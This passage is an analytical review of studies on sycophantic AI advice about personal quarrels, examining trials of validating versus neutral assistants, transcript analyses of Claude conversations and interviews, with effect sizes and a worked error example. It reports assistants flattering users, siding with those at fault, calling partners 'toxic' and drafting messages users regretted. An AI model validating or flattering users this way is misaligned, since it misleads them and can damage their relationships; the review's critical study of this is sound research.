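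These studies mostly cover the user's relationships with people other than the one they are seeking advice about. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about social life in general and about confidants, the friends, relatives and partners people would normally go to for advice. Confidants matter in a quarrel because they can tell users they were in the wrong, which a validating assistant won't do. If users stop consulting them, they may have nobody left who will tell them this.

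### The support people want from friends

In study 1, 228 US adults described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Half rated how important it would be to get several kinds of support from a particular person close to them, and the other half did the same for support from an AI system. The table shows their answers alongside those from study 2, the experiment in which 391 people rated the support they got from a validating or a neutral assistant.

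| Kind of support | Valued more from a close person than from AI (study 1, d) | Rated higher for the validating assistant than for the neutral one (study 2, d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence and clarity about next steps) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04, not significant | 0.07, not significant |

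The two columns follow a similar pattern. A validating assistant has an advantage over a neutral one mainly in emotional and esteem support, which people want mostly from those close to them. It has no detectable advantage in practical advice, which people want about equally from an assistant and from those close to them.

Ibrahim and colleagues take this to mean that validating assistants can fill a role that people associate with friends and family. But nobody in study 2 talked to a friend, so we can't tell whether the assistant's support was comparable to a friend's. We also can't subtract one column from the other, because one measures how much people want a kind of support and the other measures how much of it they felt they got.

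### Expectations after one conversation

Study 3 looked at how people expect to get on with a confidant after talking to an assistant. Its 592 participants described a personal situation, named the person they would normally discuss it with, and rated how close they were to that person. They then talked the situation over with either a validating or a neutral assistant, and afterwards imagined discussing it with their confidant.

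People who had used the validating assistant expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand them (d = 0.18, p = 0.03). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26, p = 0.002). If we randomly paired one person from each group, the person who had received validation would expect more effort in about 55 of 100 pairs, and would feel more strongly that they had talked enough in about 57. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the effect on expected effort runs from 0.02 to 0.34, so the true effect could be negligible.

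Feeling that one has talked enough is not necessarily bad. Someone who has settled a minor worry doesn't need to go over it again with a friend. The feeling does more harm when the user has behaved badly and the friend would have pointed that out. The study can't distinguish these cases, and it did not track whether participants later talked to their confidants or how hard they found it.

The neutral assistant may also have caused part of the difference. Hearing several perspectives could give people more to discuss with a friend, and cold replies could make the friend seem easier to talk to. Without a group that didn't chat with an assistant, we can't tell whether validation raised the effort people expected talking to a friend to take or neutrality lowered it.

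When the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner, the effects were 0.21 for effort and 0.29 for having talked enough, barely higher than the overall figures. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a validating assistant may compete differently with different kinds of relationship. That is possible, but such a small difference is little evidence for it. How close people felt to their confidant made no detectable difference to either effect.

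### The design of the three-week trial

For study 4, the researchers recruited 1,400 US adults through Prolific, in proportions that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analyzed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to a validating, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a group that used no assistant for the study. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 340 people.

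Participants with an assistant had twelve conversations, four a week, each 7 to 20 turns long. For each conversation, they chose from 16 topics, which included relationships, careers and everyday habits. The researchers wrote the topics around questionable behavior that the user had already engaged in or was considering. Some of it affected other people, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, and some mainly affected the user, such as neglecting sleep or coping with stress in unhealthy ways.

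Uncritical approval could be harmful in such situations, and the three assistants should also differ most in them. This made the trial more likely to find an effect if there was one. It also meant that participants got more personal advice than most users do. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages.

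None of the three assistants kept any memory of earlier conversations. Participants did not know which version they had. The group without an assistant only answered a survey at the beginning and another at the end.

The researchers named four primary outcomes in advance. Surveys before and after the trial measured three of them: how well understood people felt by others, their intellectual humility (roughly, how ready they were to accept that they might be mistaken), and their self-enhancement (the tendency to rate oneself more favorably than others). The fourth, measured weekly, was how inclined people were to seek personal advice from their assistant compared with close friends and family.

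### What changed and what didn't

Only the weekly measure of where people would seek advice differed significantly between the validating and neutral groups. The table also includes two other measures of social life.

| Outcome | Validating minus neutral (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination toward the assistant over close others | +0.19 | 0.034 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
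| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | +0.11 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | 0.719 |

On average, people in both groups still preferred to ask those close to them for advice, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those who used the validating assistant. The abstract describes these users as having become "nearly as likely" to seek advice from the assistant as from friends and family. Because the two groups differed so little, most of this similarity must come from something other than validation, such as regular practice at confiding in a chatbot or an existing willingness to do so.

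The change implied by "became" is also hard to verify. Participants answered questions about "an AI chatbot" in general before the trial and about their own assistant in the weekly surveys, so their answers don't measure change on a single question. The difference between the groups appeared early and persisted without obviously growing over the three weeks. A narrower gap also doesn't mean that people wanted less advice from their friends, since it would narrow if they just thought better of the assistant.

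Both groups were fairly satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 in the validating group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of about 3%. If one person were chosen at random from each group, the person with the validating assistant would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

Three weeks of approval did not make people noticeably less humble or more convinced of their superiority, which is somewhat reassuring. But in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, even brief validating conversations raised people's ratings of themselves. That effect may fade quickly, or advice about one's own doubtful conduct may be less flattering than agreement about politics. There was also weak evidence that participants rated themselves more favorably than particular people they knew, a comparison that would matter more in a quarrel than one with the average person.

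Small effects could still exist where the trial found none. For feeling understood by others, the published p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.23 to +0.07, so this feeling could have fallen as much as satisfaction did. The interval for time spent with others runs from roughly −0.19 to +0.13. The trial would probably have detected a large-scale withdrawal from friends, but not a slight drop in time spent with them.

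People felt more understood by the validating assistant than by either alternative, found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues nevertheless found no difference in emotional well-being between the three assistants. Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by both the validating and the neutral assistant, and this feeling grew faster with the validating one. Neither assistant could remember earlier conversations, so the growth must have come from users getting used to the assistant or from changes in what they told it.

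### Does the assistant make friends look worse by comparison?

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when an assistant understands people effortlessly, they judge everyone else by a higher standard. Their separate experiment with 1,099 people found no increase in blame after one conversation. This is evidence against a simpler explanation they had considered, that validation turns people against those they are in conflict with.

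Their evidence for the comparison is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate variable. Here the variable was the gap between how understood people felt by others and how understood they felt by their assistant. The calculation has three steps:

- In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the assistant. In the validating group, the gap was 0.13 points, so validation narrowed it by 0.43.
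- Among people with the same kind of assistant, those with a wider gap were more satisfied with their social interactions. The published result implies about 0.18 points of satisfaction for each point of gap.
- Multiplying 0.43 by 0.18 gives about 0.08 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.14), or 41% of the total difference in satisfaction.

After accounting for the gap, the remaining difference in satisfaction was no longer significant (p = 0.13). Ibrahim and colleagues infer that satisfaction fell because of how close the assistant came to the people in users' lives. But the remaining difference is about 0.11 points, more than half of the original, so some other cause may account for most of the effect. The smaller difference was not significant because the trial could not measure it precisely enough.

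The second step is also weak causal evidence, because only the assistant was randomized, not how understood people felt. Someone who has a bad week with their family will probably report both being less satisfied and feeling less understood by other people, and the analysis would count that as support for the theory.

Using a gap as the variable can also produce a misleading indirect effect. Suppose that satisfaction depended only on how well people's friends understood them, and that the assistant had no influence on satisfaction. People with understanding friends would have both a wide gap and high satisfaction. The validating assistant would still narrow the gap, because people feel more understood by it. Multiplying the assistant's effect on the gap by the gap's association with satisfaction would then yield an indirect effect, even though no one had compared their friends with a chatbot.

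The trial's other results suggest that something like this may have happened. Feeling understood by the assistant did not on its own explain the fall in satisfaction, and validation had no detectable effect on how understood people felt by others. If the assistant had raised people's standards, we might expect them to feel less understood by their friends, but there is little evidence that they did.

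A similar analysis of why people leaned toward the assistant for advice has fewer of these difficulties. Feeling understood by it accounted for 59% of the effect, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good afterwards for 34%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Feeling more certain did not explain the effect. People who like an assistant tend to rate it highly on everything, so we can't tell from these figures which quality attracts them. Still, the figures suggest that people return more for the experience of the conversation than for a feeling of certainty.

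Validation might lower satisfaction in a more ordinary way. If an assistant approves of refusing to help a friend, the user may refuse, and their next meeting with that friend may go badly. Ibrahim and colleagues call the change in satisfaction "perceptual rather than behavioral" because people spent as much time with others as before. But time spent together doesn't measure how people treated each other.

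### How much weight can the trial bear?

Half of the paper's title is about the satisfaction result, but the researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four primary outcomes. Three of those four showed no significant effect.

They adjusted the p-value of 0.022 for comparisons with more than one group, but apparently not for the number of outcomes they examined. If a trial measured ten unrelated outcomes and the treatment affected none of them, there would be about a 20% chance of at least one p-value this low. The result is therefore only suggestive, but it is a good reason to run another trial with satisfaction as the main outcome.

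A larger uncertainty is how the validating assistant affected people's satisfaction with their social lives compared with having no assistant. Its users may have become less satisfied, or users of the neutral assistant may have become more satisfied, for instance because hearing several perspectives helped them get along with people. The group without an assistant could have settled this, but satisfaction was measured in weekly surveys, which that group did not take. The main article compares satisfaction only between users of the validating and neutral assistants, so it is also unclear whether people with a challenging assistant were any happier with their social lives.

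Three of the trial's four groups used AI, and the finding about satisfaction with real-life interactions comes from comparing two of those three. *New study*, a post in the psychology newsletter Techno Sapiens, reports that "those in the AI condition" ended up less satisfied, as though the trial had compared using AI with not using it.

Dropout is a smaller concern, since it was similar for all three assistants and the researchers kept the data of people who missed sessions. It was lower in the group without an assistant, where 10% did not complete both surveys. Comparisons with that group are slightly less reliable, because people who stayed in a study with twelve conversations may differ from people who only had to answer two surveys.

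Ibrahim and colleagues write that sycophancy can have "lasting effects even on the median user". The trial ended when the conversations did, so nobody knows whether the differences lasted afterward. The claim about the median user relies on tests that did not find stronger effects among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. Like the tests of personal traits by Cheng and colleagues, these tests could have missed even large differences between kinds of users.

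The researchers also point out that small effects can matter when hundreds of millions of people use these products. This is true if the effects persist and if ordinary use resembles the trial. Someone who asks about a quarrel twice a year gets far less validating advice than the trial participants did, while someone who confides in an assistant every night may get much more.

### Five days with a personalized assistant

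A second long-term experiment, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), studied relationship advice but did not vary how validating the advice was. Its 992 participants talked to an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics ranged from what makes a healthy relationship to a time someone had hurt them, and on the last day they planned a difficult conversation. For one group, the assistant had no information about the participants. For another, it received summaries of their previous chats, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their life and personality.

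After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an expert or an acquaintance. After adjustment for initial comfort, the chatbot scored 0.62 points higher than friends and 1.26 points higher than acquaintances. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people for advice fell among participants whose assistant had no information about them and those whose assistant remembered earlier chats, but held steady among those whose assistant had the questionnaire profile. This resembles the shift toward the assistant in the three-week trial, although the assistants here were not instructed to validate users.

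The evidence for the profile's protective effect is uneven. People in the profile group were significantly more comfortable asking experts than people with the uninformed assistant, by 0.30 points, but the 0.25-point difference for friends was not significant. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers yesterday's chat seems more human and so replaces human advisers more easily, while one that draws on a large file of data seems like a machine. This explanation doesn't account for why comfort also fell with the assistant that remembered nothing.

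The fall is hard to interpret because everyone in the study used an assistant. Answering questions about strained relationships for five days might make people warier of discussing them with friends, regardless of what they had talked to. Participants also became more accepting of others turning to chatbots for advice, care and friendship, and of sharing intimate information with chatbots. Some of that change could reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted to hear.

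Ibrahim and colleagues expect memory and personalization to strengthen the effects they found, because an assistant that knows a user's history can provide the feeling of being understood with even less effort. They did not test this. In the five-day study, people felt closer to their assistant by about 0.15 points with each session, but neither memory nor the profile sped this up over that period.

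After the first session, both personalized groups were also less inclined to take the assistant's suggestions than the uninformed group (d = 0.35 and 0.41). The assistant with memory had nothing to remember yet, so something else about its instructions to personalize must have put people off. Receptiveness then rose in all three groups. An assistant that used its knowledge of the user to make its approval more convincing might have a different effect, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest studying personalization and sycophancy together next.

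### Validation or simply using AI?

If confiding in any assistant replaces talking to friends, comparing two assistants will not reveal it, because both groups would see their friends less. A trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this could happen. In the trial, 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

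Validation probably had little to do with it. More than four in five participants said they used AI mostly for productivity, and in written answers they described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an assistant. So the unchanged social time in the three-week trial means that a validating assistant displaced no more contact than a neutral one did, though both may have displaced some.

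By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, had no overall effect on users' loneliness or their relationships with other people. In the 21-day trial, 183 people either chatted daily with the companion or played word games. With so few participants, though, the trial could not reliably detect effects smaller than about twice the difference in satisfaction between the validating and neutral assistants.

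## What do people actually do after taking such advice?

No published study appears to have measured whether people who receive validating advice apologize less, make up less often or end more relationships. The nearest evidence concerns AI advice in general. In a large British trial, about three quarters of people said they had followed an assistant's personal advice. In transcripts of conversations with Claude, some users sent messages it had drafted and then regretted it. Interviews and press reports describe some relationships that got better and others that got worse.

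### How far do intentions predict behavior?

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behavior, so differences in intention statistically account for about 28% of the variation in what people do. But we can't infer from a correlation how people will act if their intentions change. People who intend to exercise, for example, may already differ from those who don't in health, money and free time.

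In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experimental tests of whether strengthening people's intentions changes what they do. Each test randomly assigned people to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intention or to a comparison group, then compared the two groups' behavior. On average, the groups differed by d = 0.66 in intention and d = 0.36 in behavior, so the effect on behavior was a little over half as large.

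In the live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues, the gap in repair intention was about 0.3. By the same ratio, the gap in actual attempts to make amends would be roughly 0.15. If half of the people who heard disapproval made amends, about 44% of those who heard validation would.

There are several reasons not to rely on this figure. Webb and Sheeran included only treatments that had clearly changed people's intentions, and the average change was more than twice as large as the gap in the live-chat study. A small shift might not affect conduct at all if people act only once their intention is strong enough. Webb and Sheeran also found that the ratio depended on the treatment and the study's methods, and McDermott notes that their result contrasts with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau. In *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a review of this research, Sheeran and Webb add that statistical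 simulations show that changing an intention doesn't guarantee a change in behavior.

The ratio doesn't isolate the effect of intention either. A course that strengthens people's intention to quit smoking may also teach them how to quit, which could change their behavior by itself. People don't learn a comparable skill from a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel.

Repair intention covers what people think they should do, even if they don't plan to do it. Whether someone apologizes also depends on the other person, who may bring up the quarrel, apologize first or refuse to talk. Some people will apologize to restore the peace regardless of what an assistant has told them.

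The true effect could also be larger than 0.15, because repair intention doesn't cover hostile acts such as sending an accusing message. An assistant that has just taken the user's side can write that message seconds later.

Cheng and colleagues could not have learned much by contacting their participants again, because they had told the participants right after the ratings that the assistant's opinion was scripted. In their research, fewer people apologized in their letters after being validated, but those letters were almost certainly addressed to fictional characters. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues recorded how much time people spent with others but not how they treated them.

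### Following an assistant's advice

The best evidence that people act on personal advice from AI comes from a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025, a sample of 2,302 UK adults that broadly matched the census talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as their topic and answered 16 questions about their situation.

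Each participant then talked to one of nine versions of the model, chosen at random. Eight gave personal advice, and their instructions differed in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete steps, and included the participant's personal information. The ninth discussed the participant's hobbies and interests instead. Two to three weeks later, 2,190 of the participants answered a second survey, which asked whether they had followed the advice.

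| Group | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Personal advice, all eight versions | 75.6% |
| Personal advice, model had personal information | 77.7% |
| Personal advice, model had no personal information | 73.6% |
| Conversation about hobbies | 59.5% |
| Discussed health | 73.0% |
| Discussed relationships | 70.5% |
| Discussed careers | 64.8% |

The rates for the three topics are all below the overall 75.6%, presumably because they come from a separate classification of the conversations, which covered a somewhat different set of people. The rate for relationships did not differ significantly from the other two.

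People can truthfully say they followed an assistant's advice after very little effort if the advice was to listen more or take a walk before replying. In the hobby group, nearly six in ten reported following advice from a casual chat, which shows how readily people say they did. The survey also can't separate people who acted because of the advice from people who would have done the same thing anyway.

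Still, participants reported acting on more than trivial suggestions. Luettgau and colleagues had a language model rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice was. More than 60% of people said they had followed advice with high or very high stakes. The rate was 62% among those who considered their problem very severe. However, an automatic filter replaced the few replies it judged potentially harmful, so the trial can't show whether people would have followed bad advice as readily.

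People who said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. This suggests that intentions help predict behavior in this area too, but both answers came from the same person, who may have wanted to seem consistent. Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

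In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, self-reports did not fully match behavior. People whose assistant remembered earlier chats did not report revealing more about themselves than people whose assistant remembered nothing. But when the researchers counted personal disclosures in the messages, the number rose slightly faster in the group with memory.

Following the advice did not make people better off in any lasting way. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and other matters into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed hobbies, and by the second survey the two groups no longer differed. Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of the hobby group. People who are ready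 to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is.

Luettgau and colleagues did not test validation, since none of the nine versions had instructions to take the user's side or to question it. They had GPT-4o grade the transcripts for five kinds of sycophancy, and the overall score had no reliable link to whether people followed the advice. In a separate analysis of each kind, which the researchers had not planned in advance, people reported following advice more often if the model had flattered them or seemed to be seeking their approval. The researchers caution that people who draw flattery out of a chatbot may also be more inclined to do what it suggests. They do not single out excessive agreement, the kind closest to validating advice.

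These figures are also hard to apply to quarrels. If an assistant tells someone that they have nothing to apologize for, following the advice means doing nothing, and a survey about advice followed is likely to miss that. Participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and approval of something they had already done would rarely surprise them. The trial shows that people act on suggestions, but it provides little evidence about what they do after being told they were right.

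### What users told Claude they had done

Transcripts can record people describing what they did soon after they did it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that the assistant had led users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their own values.

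The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, used Claude models to read the conversations. A small model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation, from none to severe, on its potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgments or actions. If the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked whether the user had written anything that suggested the harm had occurred, such as an expression of regret. Finally, the system grouped similar conversations and summarized each group so that the researchers didn't have to read private chats.

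Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any domain, compared with under 1% for software development. Signs of actual distortion were far rarer. Opus 4.5 flagged distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720 in this sample) and distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). Software made up around 40% of the total, so the rates for conversations about relationships are probably higher.

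One summary describes about 50 cases in which users sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many immediately regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition" (illustrative phrases, not exact quotations). Some of the conflicts escalated, and some recipients blocked the sender.

Another summary covers about 50 users who had adopted false beliefs, mostly elaborate conspiracy theories but also ideas about what a romantic interest secretly felt. Some of these users sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most of them kept their beliefs and expressed no regret.

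The pattern most like validating advice in a quarrel comes from conversations with potential for distorted value judgments. Claude told users that their actions were right, labeled their partners "toxic" or "gaslighting", and sometimes told them to leave. According to the summary, users decided to end relationships based directly on these verdicts. Yet Sharma and colleagues recorded no cases of demonstrably distorted value judgments.

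This is because their method detects such a case only if the user recognizes the harm in the same conversation. Someone the assistant has persuaded that leaving was right wouldn't regret it, so the method would miss them. If validation makes people surer of themselves, as the experiments suggest it may, it would also make them less likely to be counted.

Sharma and colleagues call their rates a likely lower bound because many people never return to the chat to say how things turned out. That is reasonable, but false alarms could also inflate the rates considerably when events are this rare. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018%. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but that standard is too loose to rule out errors of that size.

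The analysis also has no comparison group. People also regret messages they write without a chatbot, and Claude may have talked other users out of sending worse ones. The 50 cases of regret involve wording that Claude supplied, and the summary doesn't indicate whether Claude had also told those users they were in the right.

Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its study of personal guidance. Transcripts can't show how people acted afterwards, whether Claude changed their minds, or whom they would have asked instead. The company suggests interviewing users after they receive guidance.

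### Interviews, therapy and surveys

For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, 21 of them Chinese, who had asked an AI how to handle situations with people in their lives. About half saw little or no effect on their relationships, and the other half said the advice had helped. One man credited it with getting him a girlfriend.

In one of the two more detailed accounts, a woman who had lost all her money in a scam felt that her parents blamed her for it. The AI suggested that they were probably worried, and after she explained her feelings to them, the tension eased. In the other, a blind man was heartbroken because his parents would not let him attend his grandfather's funeral, which he took to mean that they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they feared the grief and the crowd would be too much for him. He said this brought him closer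 to his family.

In both cases the assistant gave a kinder account of the absent person instead of telling users that they were right. Several participants said they preferred AI because their friends always took their side, though they may have overestimated the AI's neutrality. The improvements that Wan and Hwang report are not evidence that validation is harmless, because the advice in the most detailed cases did not validate users.

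We also can't infer how common either experience is from an even split among 26 people. Wan and Hwang recruited active users through social media posts and personal contacts, so someone who gave up on AI after it made a fight worse would have been unlikely to respond. The participants themselves judged how the AI affected their relationships, and some thought its tendency to avoid conflict might hide deeper problems.

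In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), some participants said suggestions from AI had improved their relationships. One said the AI had helped them "get along, not cause conflict". Those who improved often treated the AI as a source of suggestions and kept in mind how it differed from a human relationship.

A randomized trial provides a partial check on such accounts. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels and colleagues tested a chatbot built for relationship support. According to *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, a study of ChatGPT's therapeutic skills, adults with a specific relationship problem had either one session with the chatbot or a writing task in which they reconsidered a conflict. Both groups improved by similar amounts, including in relationship satisfaction. The trial had no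 group that did neither, so some or all of the improvement could have come with time. The results are also weak evidence about general assistants that take the user's side, because Amanda was designed for relationship support.

Therapists might observe more, because they often hear both partners and see them over months. *Generative AI as a Relational Bridge in Couples Counseling* (2026), an article in *The Family Journal*, reports that couples increasingly use AI for relationship advice and emotional support before or between sessions. This does not show how the advice affects them. Even a therapist who found AI involved in most of their clients' quarrels could not tell whether it had caused them, since couples in therapy are already in difficulty, which may make them more likely to ask a chatbot.

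eCommerceNews' *AI in love lives* (2026) reports that in a company's survey of 1,000 US adults in relationships, 16% said a partner's reliance on AI advice had led them to end a relationship, or would lead them to. This is the only available survey figure, and it doesn't show how often relationships end over AI advice because the question combined people who had left a partner with people who only imagined leaving. The question also concerned objections to the use of AI, which someone might have even if the advice was excellent.

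### The absent person's account

Almost all of this evidence comes from the person who consulted the assistant. One exception is a letter to an Irish Times advice column, *It's like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026). The writer's husband says he now feels "fully heard". She feels "very judged by AI" and suspects that "he loves getting told that he is in the right". Her letter shows that a partner can experience validating advice as a judgment against them, although her husband might describe the same conversations differently. It can't show whether the marriage would have been happier without the assistant, and it may not be typical, because newspapers choose letters that will interest readers.

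*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) draws on 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication, 26 of them from people whose partners had used it. One man felt "ambushed" during arguments because his girlfriend kept consulting ChatGPT. Another person complained that their partner turned to it first every time they argued. A wife learned that her husband had used it to write every card he gave her and every apology he had made for several months.

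The last case shows why counting apologies would not be enough. A researcher who recorded only whether the husband apologized would have classed each apology as a repair, but people who discover such help can come to doubt everything their partner has written to them. A useful study would therefore have to ask the recipient how sincere the apology seemed.

Some reactions were more favorable. One couple who kept arguing about chores had ChatGPT's voice mode explain each side to the other. A woman interviewed by Wan and Hwang said she was moved almost to tears when she learned that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her.

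Negative reactions to discovering a partner's use of AI far outnumbered positive ones in the posts Wang and Luppi collected, but this is weak evidence about couples in general. They searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and they acknowledge that this probably turned up too many secret and disputed cases. People who don't mind their partner's use of AI also have little reason to post about it. Most of the accounts concern borrowed wording or the mere use of a chatbot in an argument, so they don't isolate what happens when the assistant approves of one side.

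No published study appears to have systematically asked the person a user sought advice about what the user did after receiving validating advice. *ASIDE* (2026) shows that such a study would be feasible. Ten couples used a tool in which both partners first gave their own interpretation of an old quarrel and then looked at the two accounts together. Thirteen of the 20 participants had used AI tools after conflicts. The researchers required consent from both partners, ended the session if either withdrew, and excluded relationships with violence. They also required couples to still have the text messages from the quarrel, which provide a record that doesn't depend on memory.

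A study of validating advice could recruit couples in the same way, randomly give one partner a validating or a neutral assistant for some weeks, and question the other partner without revealing which assistant was used. If the effect on behavior were as small as the rough figure of 0.15, the study would need about 700 couples per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The main obstacle is ethical, because this study would have to let people act on the advice before they learned it was scripted. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing an ordinary assistant with a less validating version, so no couple received more one-sided advice than the public already gets.

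## When is being less willing to apologize a bad outcome?

Being less willing to make amends is harmful when the user behaved badly and owes the other person an apology, but it may be a correction if the user did nothing wrong. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues can't show which happened in real quarrels, because nobody established who was at fault. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm because someone outside the experiment had judged who was at fault.

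### Who was at fault?

In the vignette studies, participants took the role of a person whom Reddit had blamed. On average, they rated that person's conduct as more right than wrong after validation and more wrong than right after criticism. If Reddit's verdict was correct, validation led participants to the wrong conclusion and criticism led them to the right one.

The verdict is open to doubt, though, because it rests on a single Reddit comment per post, which Cheng and colleagues call a proxy for ground truth. In the quarrel over the Cartier ring, the parent had bought the cousin's daughter the same presents as their own daughter because the two girls were close. Readers will disagree about whether that was tactless or just generous.

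In the quarrel about cooking dinner, the mother may have been right that her daughter didn't have to cook, but wrong to call her sister delusional. If so, she would owe an apology for the insult but not for the refusal, and a single rating from wrong to right can't show both.

No outside group judged who was in the wrong in the live-chat conflicts. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous conflicts partly so that people's views would be open to change. In their preprint, they introduce the results of both the vignettes and the live chats as coming from scenarios where the consensus was that the user was in the wrong, but in the *Science* article they make this claim only about the vignettes.

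Each assistant's verdict in study 3 was also fixed before the participant typed anything. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the validating verdict was correct. If they left the chat more confident than they would have been after criticism, that was a good result.

The average ratings don't establish that validation was the source of the error. If the conflicts really were ambiguous, a fair rating would be near 4, the middle of the scale. People who heard criticism averaged 4.1, while people who heard validation averaged 5.1. But the 4.1 average could include blameless people whom the assistant had persuaded to lower their ratings and guilty people who had refused to lower theirs. A type of conflict, such as leaving someone out of a party, can also be ambiguous even when the facts of a particular case clearly favor one side.

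### A worked example

In a made-up example, 100 people ask for advice about a quarrel, and 60 of them were at fault while 40 were not. One adviser validates everyone, a second faults everyone, and a third judges 80% of each group correctly.

| Adviser | At fault, but told they were right | Not at fault, but told they were wrong | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates everyone | 60 | 0 | 60 |
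| Faults everyone | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct 80% of the time | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The adviser that faults everyone makes fewer errors than the one that validates everyone only because most of these users were at fault. If 30 of the 100 had been at fault, validating everyone would produce 30 errors and faulting everyone would produce 70. The adviser that is right 80% of the time would still make 20 errors, so validating everyone would beat it only if fewer than 20 users were at fault.

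The two kinds of error may not be equally bad. If wrongly blaming someone is *k* times as bad as wrongly clearing someone, the weighted error totals are 60 for validating everyone, 40*k* for faulting everyone, and 12 + 8*k* for the 80% adviser. Validating everyone is then better than faulting everyone if *k* is above 1.5, as it is for a person who thinks false blame is twice as bad as false approval. But validating everyone is better than the 80% adviser only if *k* is above 6.

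Approval from the 80% adviser is also more informative. That adviser approves of 44 people, and 32 of them, or 73%, deserve it. When an adviser approves of everyone, 40% deserve it, which is the same as the share of users who weren't at fault, so users can't learn anything from its approval about whether they were at fault.

Study 3 compared an adviser that validated everyone with one that faulted everyone. Repair intention was 0.49 points lower after validation. If the advice affected everyone equally, that difference would have been the same however many participants were at fault, so we can't infer from it how many people the validating adviser misled.

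An accuracy of 80% may be hard to reach when an assistant has only one side of the story. The models in study 1 cleared about half of the posters whom Reddit had blamed, so by Reddit's standard they were wrong about half of the people at fault. An assistant could wrongly clear or wrongly blame fewer people by declining to give a verdict when the account leaves too much out.

### Which people should set the standard?

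In a letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (July 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University's School of Life Sciences questions the standard of accuracy that Cheng and colleagues used for advice. Meng accepts that their experiments show a causal effect on users.

*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), a Simanaitis Says blog post that quotes both sides of the exchange, reports Meng's objection to the human baseline in study 1. Meng argues that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to each other in ordinary life, where "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically". Meng adds that making assistants less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic and less useful, and that the right balance is still unknown, particularly for vulnerable people.

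Cheng and colleagues replied in the same issue, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. People use assistants as advisers, neutral outsiders, editors and helpers, and they expect agreement more often in some roles than in others. Many users expect one assistant to fill several of these roles, so no single human baseline fits. The researchers used people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as external and neutral, and they wanted to know whether it sides with the user anyway. Their results also held when they used paid online workers as the baseline.

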